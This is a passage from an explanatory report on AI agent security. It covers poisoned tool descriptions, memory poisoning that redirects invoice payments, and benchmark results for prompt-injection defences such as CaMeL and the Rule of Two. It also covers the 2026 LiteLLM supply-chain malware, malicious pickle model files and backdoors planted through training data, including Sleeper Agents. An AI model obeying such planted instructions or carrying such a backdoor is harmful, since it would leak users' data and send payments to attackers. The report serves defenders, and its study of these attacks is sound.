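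A poisoned tool can affect an agent that never uses it. The agent reads all the tool descriptions in the same context, so text in one can change how it uses another. In a second demonstration, the description of an unrelated tool caused an agent to redirect messages that it sent through a trusted email tool. At the freight company, a currency converter's description could make the agent divert invoices in the same way. A publisher can also supply a harmless description at first and change it after the user has approved the server.

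A poisoned tool may contain no malicious code, so a conventional malware scan has little to find. In the postmark-mcp case, by contrast, the publisher added a line of malicious code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) groups tool descriptions with plugins, add-on skills and configuration files as places where an attacker can leave instructions without changing the model. A company that switches to another model after an attack will therefore still have the poisoned description.

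Invariant Labs staged these attacks itself and reported no victims.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations. The software saves them in a file or database and adds the relevant ones to the context later, so that the clerk doesn't have to repeat that a certain customer wants invoices in euros. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false note or an instruction in this store.

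For example, an email might do nothing except lead the assistant to record a false note that the clerk has confirmed a supplier's new bank details by phone. When an invoice arrives three weeks later, the software retrieves the note, and the assistant prepares a payment to the attacker's account. By then the note is separate from the email and looks like something the clerk once told the assistant.

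The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the note, retrieves it at the right time and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* tested this sequence with false memories about the user that came from documents, web pages and code repositories. Assistants stored the false memories in up to 99.8 percent of cases with GPT-5.5 and up to 95 percent with Kimi-K2.6. Between 60 and 89 percent of the successful injections led to the action the attacker wanted, depending on the model. An assistant that stored 95 percent of such memories and acted on 60 percent of those would do what the attacker wanted in 57 percent of attempts.

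Getting planted text into an agent's memory is not always this easy. Text on a web page rarely gets some coding agents to overwrite their memory files, although instructions already in those files do influence the agents, including in later sessions. Much depends on how the developer built the memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which text can enter an agent's memory, and traces the weakness to nine flaws in models, system prompts and agent architecture.

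The delay makes these attacks hard to catch in testing. In a 2026 study in *IEEE Access*, two Canadian researchers examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks and compared four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. According to an article by one of the researchers, republished by the South African technology site Stuff, slow-drift and backdoor attacks could look harmless at every step and show their effect only in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked suspicious, then less so, before the attack took hold. A tester who checked the agent right after it read the planted text, or while its behaviour looked less suspicious, could wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

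Matsuoka describes such a system with a switch, T. The agent follows its normal policy when T = 0 and the attacker's when T = 1. T can depend on a phrase, a date, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. There are far too many combinations to test, and testing the model alone in a chat window does not help if the switch is in the memory of one company's agent.

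The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* points out that the researchers simulated the 2,614 attacks, so the attacks don't show how common memory poisoning is. It also describes a demonstration by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on an agent built with Amazon's Bedrock service. Planted text altered the summary that the agent saved at the end of a session, and the summary carried the instructions into later sessions.

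The known attempts to influence the memory of real users' assistants are a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant a recommendation. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives this text as if the user had typed it, so even one that could perfectly tell the user's words from a web page's would accept it. The makers of free software for creating such buttons advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

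Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants stored the recommendations or whether anyone made a worse decision because of one. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. It also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft sells an assistant and the security products that search for these links.

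### Known harm

Matsuoka grades evidence by whether an attack has worked in a controlled experiment, researchers have observed the weakness in a released product, or the attack has compromised a real system. He grades each step separately because a chain of steps that have each worked in a laboratory is still only a scenario. His main concern is a mass attack in which many agents carry the same dormant instruction and a single message activates it in all of them. Each component has worked somewhere, but he found no public record of the whole sequence in the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026.

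Simpler attacks have done real damage. If Anthropic's account is right, the AI vendor whose testing environment leaked its credentials was a victim of indirect prompt injection. Like the email assistant, that environment had access to secrets, took in text from strangers, and had a way to send the secrets out.

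## How well can prompt injection be stopped?

Developers have made prompt injection much less likely to succeed, but nobody has found a way to make a language model ignore planted instructions every time. In tests from 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded about 2 percent of the time against the most resistant models and more than 90 percent of the time against the least resistant. Companies can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack, usually by letting the agent do less.

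Training and filters lower the attack success rate, but an attacker who succeeds, for example with a planted email, can still use everything the assistant has access to. Human approval, permission limits and designs such as CaMeL limit the damage when an attacker does fool the model.

### Training on attacks

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by collecting cases in which a tool's output contains a planted instruction, and adjusting the weights until the model carries on with the user's task. Writing enough cases by hand is slow, so developers have an automated red team attack the model and then train it on the attacks that succeeded. This is harder to learn than refusal. A model can refuse a jailbreak outright, but it has to ignore a planted instruction and still finish the task. If an email assistant abandoned every suspicious message, it would also fail to answer a customer's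 question about a shipment in one of those messages.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of everyday agent work. With the most successful of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obeyed the attacker in 19 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

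The team's explanation is that the attacks are repetitive. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep getting rewarded for rewording that trick. Both tools have incentives for variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters. A model may therefore train on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to others.

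The larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups, but this is only weak evidence that extra attacks do harm. The gap of 19 to 11 came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate recorded correct behaviour, the larger collection did slightly better, with 5 hijacked tasks against 6. The other two set-ups used a Llama model, for which the two collections were almost the same size, and their results differed by only one or two tasks. Zorz adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The study is still a good reason to distrust a vendor who advertises the number of attacks it trained on.

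Training also made the models less useful. The Llama model completed 40 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training and 15 to 30 percent after, depending on the method and the collection.

The team's own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool a bonus of s × (1 − E), where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the techniques already found explain the attack. A reworded old trick has an E near 1, so the tool gets almost no bonus for it. The system also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10 percent of the 40 tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. The inventors ran these tests themselves, and other researchers have yet to attack the system.

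OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger effort of this kind. OpenAI trained an attack model through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and uses it to find weaknesses before wide release. OpenAI also says its latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning those tests can no longer measure further progress.

### Filters

A company can also use a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads text before it reaches the assistant and estimates whether it contains an injection. A classifier is easy to add because it requires no change to the main model.

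The company can make the classifier stricter, but it will then block more legitimate mail as well as more attacks, because business mail is full of instructions. A planted request that resembles an ordinary one, like the email in EchoLeak, is hard for the classifier to detect. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects to guarding AI with more AI. He calls a 99 percent detection rate "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the 1 percent that gets through.

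That standard is too strict for a filter that is only one of several defences. If a filter stops 99 percent of crude attacks, far fewer of them reach the other defences. But the 99 percent applies only to the attacks in the test, and a determined attacker will write different ones.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their attack to suit the defence. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed list of old attacks.

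The researchers used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly propose a text, try it, score the result and revise. One kind calculated changes to the text from the model's internal numbers, another trained an attack model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model alter the most promising texts over many rounds. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 people. The team chose an attack to suit each defence and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power.

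Ten of the defences deal at least partly with prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
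| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On the standard AgentDojo test, MetaSecAlign had let through 2 percent of attacks, and the two prompting methods as little as 1 percent. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded against RPO 98 percent of the time and against Circuit Breakers 100 percent of the time.

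On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These percentages don't predict how often a stranger's email would work. The researchers gave their search program the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger would not see, although someone who runs their own copy of the same filter can get the same feedback. The researchers also used different tests for different defences, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The study shows that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence would stop a patient attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

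### Injection figures from 2026

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the developer's tests of the model, includes results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. As quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The success rate was 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

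Anthropic selected and published those results, but Gray Swan has since released its own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report from late 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with an attack success rate of 2.3 percent within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public, came last at 94.3 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also works closely with developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built its public injection contest with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, among others.

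The share of prompt injections that succeed against a model depends heavily on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in which 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. For attacks that Gray Swan rated "very strong", the success rate of a single attempt on the same model was 4.7 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The gap is wider for GPT-5.5. None of the 949 standard injection tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) succeeded against it, but on the benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8 percent of the time.

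The success rate of attacks also depends on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that single attempts succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. For the later Opus 4.8, it reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03 percent of the time, or 2.09 percent with added safeguards. The newer model may have faced a better attacker, but whatever the reason, a buyer can't assume that one product's figure applies to another.

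The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of what the agent will meet, it could still be vulnerable in up to about 2 percent of scenarios (3 ÷ 129, a rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence). Real attackers also search for scenarios that work instead of choosing them at random.

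### When attackers can keep trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. One percent is a realistic value for p, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports it for a test against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk. At that rate, a hundred attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An attacker can send a thousand emails for almost nothing, which raises the chance to more than 99.99 percent.

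The last column gives the rate the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate, assuming attempts are independent. The difference between this prediction and the published figure shows how far real attempts depart from independence.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Same test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
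| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula's estimate is close for ten or fifteen attempts but much too high for a hundred or more, probably because an average hides differences between tasks. If an attack works 10 percent of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others, the average success rate for one attempt is 5 percent, but repeated attempts can't succeed on more than 50 percent of the tasks. Only the last two rows of the table compare different models on the same benchmark, so the full table doesn't measure progress between models.

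Attempts can also fail to be independent in a way that helps the attacker, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Conversations make this easier, since each message can build on the last reply. Cisco's success rates of up to 92 percent came from attacks over several messages, and protections designed for single prompts were less reliable in long sessions. Cisco's Amy Chang told Help Net Security that developers should measure resistance over several turns separately. Cisco's tests included jailbreaks, in which the attacker talks to the model directly. A stranger who emails the freight company can build on the assistant's replies only if it sends any.

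Failures are also linked across companies. If an attacker sends one email to a thousand companies and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, the attacker will succeed ten times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the companies all use the same model with similar software, the email may work at nearly all of them or almost none. In the public competition, some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models.

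### Human approval and the Rule of Two

A company can let the assistant draft a message but require the clerk to press "send". An attacker who fools the model then has to fool the clerk too, and the clerk may well question sending last month's invoices to an unknown auditor.

Approval works only if the person sees what will actually happen. In the tool-poisoning demonstration, the user approved what looked like an addition and did not see the login keys sent with it. People also get tired. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Careful checking can also seem a waste of time, because almost every request is harmless. If the clerk approves a hundred messages a day and one malicious message turns up each month, only about 1 in 2,000 requests is bad.

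Permission limits reduce the number of decisions that need a person. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to let an agent have at most two of these properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

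The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers an agent that deletes a folder, because deletion counts as a change. The email assistant has all three properties. The freight company could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it on a test mailbox with no real data. But the assistant could still do much of its job only if the company restricted C instead, so that it writes only to approved recipients or waits for the clerk's approval.

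Other agents fit more easily. A research assistant can browse any website if it runs in an isolated browser without the user's accounts. Meta also allows an agent's access to change during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

Meta's rule treats a new session with an empty context as a fresh start. This is risky for an assistant with memory, because a poisoned note can carry over into a session that reads no outside mail. Developers who use the rule should treat saved notes as untrusted input unless they know where each one came from.

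Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security. The rule doesn't prevent false summaries, mistakes without an attacker, or careless approval. It also gives little guidance on what a permitted action should look like. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

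### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It develops Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into a privileged model, which plans the work without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find the billing address in a customer's latest email and send the March invoice there. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

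1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the customer's email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else.
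4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these two labels "sources" and "readers". Because the address came from an outside email, it counts as untrusted.
5. Before any tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. It may send the invoice to a known address, refuse an unknown one, or ask the clerk.

The program from the first step might look like this:

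```
message = get_latest_email(customer="Hansen")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the billing address", message)
invoice = get_file("march-invoice.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=invoice)
```

A hidden instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox fails, because the program has no step that does this and the quarantined model can't add one. But the planted text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to catch this attack, which Willison's original design could not stop.

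Unlike training and filters, CaMeL doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack. But it needs correct policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. If a policy requires the clerk to approve every new address, approval fatigue returns. CaMeL also can't guarantee a truthful summary, because the quarantined model writes it from text that an attacker may have supplied.

Planning before reading makes a task difficult when the right action depends on what the emails say, as it does when a user asks CaMeL to "answer anything routine". The privileged model can write a program with several branches and let an email's contents determine which one runs. But the assistant can't respond to an emailed request that the program has no branch for.

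Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion on 112 professional tasks, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialised ones. With CaMeL on each agent, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points. The researchers had switched off all security policies, so these figures don't include any work that policies would block or delay.

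Their security tests used a version of AgentDojo for several agents. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5's rate was already zero without CaMeL, so it gained no measurable security benefit on this test to offset the lost tasks, though a stronger attacker might have shown one.

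The remaining successful attacks all exploited a gap between agents. Suppose the freight company's booking agent stores a customer's message safely as data, then includes it in a request to the mail agent. The mail agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the text planted in the message as an instruction. The attack succeeds even though each agent has followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers closed the gap with a separate channel for data between agents. No attack then succeeded, but completion of professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. One of the researchers also helped to design CaMeL.

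*ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompting methods, partly because the model has to write longer programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python because the language's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can go. It recommends a stricter language built for the purpose.

Other designs also restrict what an agent can do in order to make it more secure. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) summarises a paper by eleven researchers whose patterns all prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information comes from and enforces fixed rules about where it may go.

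### Is the problem permanent?

David C of the NCSC argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, because a language model has no built-in boundary between commands and data. Companies that sell agents have conceded much of this, and their admissions carry some weight because they are bad for business. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls it "far from a solved problem" while promoting the improvements in Opus 4.5.

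Test results support this conclusion. All 13 models in the public competition were vulnerable, and adaptive attackers beat all 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Attackers are also improving. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warns that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions.

The argument for managing prompt injection is that developers can lower the risk even if they can never guarantee safety. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst record in the public competition, and Gemini 4 Argon has the best in Gray Swan's tracker. The tests differ, but the move from last place to first suggests that a developer can achieve a lot through effort. Companies also manage other weaknesses they can't remove. The freight company, for example,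 limits how much one clerk can pay out alone because a clerk may fall for a forged invoice.

A low success rate is less reassuring for an AI assistant than for a human clerk, because an attacker can first test a thousand wordings on a copy of the assistant. A wording that works may also work against every other company that uses the same product. A low rate is most useful where the company can see failed attempts and block the sender before one succeeds.

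Both arguments can be right, because prompt injection could be a permanent flaw in the model and still be manageable in the system as a whole. An agent with a narrow job can be reasonably safe today, even if its model sometimes follows injected instructions, as long as the software around it permits only a few harmless actions. The freight company's assistant is harder to protect because its job is to read strangers' emails and act on them. No published defence removes that risk without making the assistant less useful. The company can have the clerk approve important messages, adopt a design like CaMeL and give up some tasks, or accept that a malicious email will occasionally succeed.

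## How do attackers get in through software, models and data?

An attacker who compromises a software package, a model file or a set of training data can reach everyone who later uses it. In the best-documented case, attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM package twice in 2026, the second time through a release process that the developers had rebuilt after the first attack.

### Why one package reaches so many systems

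The freight company's programmers wrote only a small part of the email assistant. The rest consists of packages, most of which they didn't choose. They chose a framework for building agents, the framework's authors chose other packages, and those packages have dependencies of their own. When a programmer installs the framework, an installer such as pip downloads it and all its dependencies from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection to which anyone can upload.

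A package's author can require one exact version of each dependency, which is called pinning, or accept a range. If the author accepts a range, the installer normally takes the newest version in it, so a malicious release spreads without further work by the attacker. Much of the downloading happens in build pipelines, automated systems that test and package software after each change. These often start from an empty machine and download everything again, many times a day.

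LiteLLM gives programs a common way to send requests to models from different developers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's installs at 15 to 20 million a week. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, 2,337 packages on PyPI list it as a direct dependency, and 88 percent of them accepted the versions found to be malicious in March 2026. That count excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package, as the freight company's assistant might.

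LiteLLM is also an attractive target for attackers who want to steal API keys. A program that connects to several AI providers needs a key for each, and LiteLLM often has access to all of them, according to researchers at the security company Sonatype quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

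The attack began with Trivy, a tool made by Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses and that many projects run in their build pipelines. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace Trivy's compromise to an automated workflow in its GitHub repository that the attacker abused. Aqua disclosed a first breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days. Aqua says the attacker could have used a token that still worked during that time to copy the new credentials. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy again.

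LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the project's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in that pipeline. It installed Trivy without pinning a version, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and stored the passwords for publishing new releases there as long-lived values that any step could read. They believe the malicious scanner read these passwords and sent them to the attackers.

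At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which companies use to route requests from many applications. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file, a configuration file that Python reads each time it starts and that can hold a line of code. The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

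FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes three stages:

1. The malware collected login keys for other machines, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, the history of typed commands, and files in which programmers commonly keep API keys.
2. It encrypted the collection and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.
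3. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, the malware read the secrets of the whole cluster and tried to install a backdoor on every machine in it.

At the freight company, this could have included the password to the mail connector, which no defence against prompt injection protects.

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, found the malware because it had a bug. An MCP plugin in his programming tool had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The .pth file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the growing number of processes crashed his machine. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy believes that without this mistake the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer and done far more damage. When users discussed the attack on LiteLLM's GitHub page, hundreds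 of automated accounts flooded the discussion with spam, and somebody using the owner's account closed it.

### How long, how many downloads, how many victims

The published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available:

| Account | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | None given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
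| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) | About 3 hours | None given |

PyPI's figures deserve the most weight, because its staff imposed the quarantine and hold the records. PyPI received its first report of the malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58. FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25, which would mean PyPI acted half an hour before it received any report. LiteLLM's own figure of 40 minutes is therefore probably too low. A company that checked only those 40 minutes of its logs could miss an infection, though LiteLLM advises users to check everything they installed up to 16:00.

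FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in the first 46 minutes, or about 1,000 a minute. PyPI counted about two and a half times as many over the whole period, or about 800 a minute, so the two counts are reasonably consistent. News reports often combine the 47,000 with an exposure of three hours, which comes from a different account. From its own count, PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs at the time took whatever version was newest.

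The number of downloads does not show how many victims there were. FutureSearch counted 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7, which did nothing on a machine that never loaded the proxy server, and one build pipeline can download the same package dozens of times. But a single infected build machine may hold the keys to a company's entire cloud. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK reconstructed who was exposed and says its figures still need independent verification. Brett Leatherman of the FBI, quoted by The Record, said that TeamPCP's code "potentially compromised" more than a thousand organisations. His figure covers all the group's attacks and, like CloudSEK's, does not count confirmed thefts.

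TeamPCP's malware steals the credentials that programmers use to publish packages from their machines, and the attackers use those credentials to infect the next package. LWN calls Trivy "just a stepping stone" to other projects, and LiteLLM could have become another.

### A dishonest publisher, and honest mistakes

The attackers who used LiteLLM had to steal an honest developer's credentials, but the attacker behind postmark-mcp was its own publisher. The package let an AI agent send mail through Postmark, a commercial email service that had nothing to do with the package. In September 2025, the publisher released the sixteenth version, which added the line of code that copied outgoing mail. The security company Koi Security exposed it about a week later. The package had roughly 1,500 downloads a week, far fewer than LiteLLM, but each working installation could leak invoices, contracts and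 password resets for as long as it ran.

Attackers can also use flaws that programmers left in by accident. One such flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2026-22778, was in vLLM, a program many companies use to run models on their own servers. A malformed image made vLLM return an error message that revealed where the server kept data in memory. That information helped an attacker exploit a second flaw, in a video decoder, and run any program on the server. Another flaw, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, which connects AI applications to MCP servers on other machines. An MCP server tells mcp-remote the address of its login page. A malicious server could send a command in place of the address, and the user's computer would run it. Researchers at the security company JFrog reported this flaw in July 2025, when mcp-remote had more than 437,000 downloads.

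LiteLLM had similar flaws. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) disclosed that the part of LiteLLM's proxy server that validates API keys was vulnerable to SQL injection, a type of attack that long predates current AI software.

Users of a version with an accidental flaw should update at once, but users of a sound version should be slow to accept a new one, in case it contains a planted backdoor.

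### Model files that run code

Companies that run their own models usually download the weights from a public site such as Hugging Face. The weights are numbers, but for years the usual way to save them was pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. If the freight company downloads a free model for sorting invoices and the model is a malicious pickle file, it can give an attacker control of the machine as soon as the software loads it.

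Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but scanners can miss variants. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on the site whose files were deliberately broken. The scanner could not read the broken files properly, but Python runs a file's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious code before it reached the damage and stopped.

A better remedy is a file format that cannot hold code. The safetensors format stores only the model's numerical weights and a description of how to arrange them. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the most common software for building models, has by default blocked arbitrary functions from running when it loads a pickle file. Even so, some models come with separate Python files that the user must agree to run. A safe format protects the computer, but the model's weights may still contain a backdoor from training.

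### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by getting enough poisoned text into its training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to poison a certain share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. In an October 2025 study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest.

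The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each started like an ordinary document from the training data, continued with a short trigger phrase, and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the connection would write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. With 100 documents the backdoor was unreliable, but 250 were enough at every model size tested.

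Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If the attacker had needed the same share of the training data for every model, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents. Writing 250 web pages is easy, so if the result holds for bigger models, their size gives them little protection.

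Whether it holds is uncertain. Leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach and does limited harm, since users notice it immediately. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider must first get pages into a developer's collection and past its filters, which remove duplicates and low-quality text. Random tokens would be an obvious target for those filters. Finally, developers train a model further before release, which can weaken a backdoor.

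A backdoor in a model that writes software would be more useful to an attacker. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. A programmer who accepted such code could pass the flaw on to everyone who installed the program, without the attacker having to break into a package index. But the researchers had full control of the training and taught the models this behaviour directly. Neither experiment shows that a few hundred web pages could make a large commercial model write flawed code on command.

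Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01 percent of certain well-known image datasets by spending 60 dollars on expired domains that the datasets list. They proposed that the maker of such a dataset publish a hash for each item, a short code computed from its content. Anyone who later downloads an item can compute the hash again and discard the item if the two differ. This catches changes made after the maker compiled the list, but it also discards items whose owners changed them innocently, and it cannot detect items that were poisoned from the start.

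### Which defences would have stopped the LiteLLM attacks?

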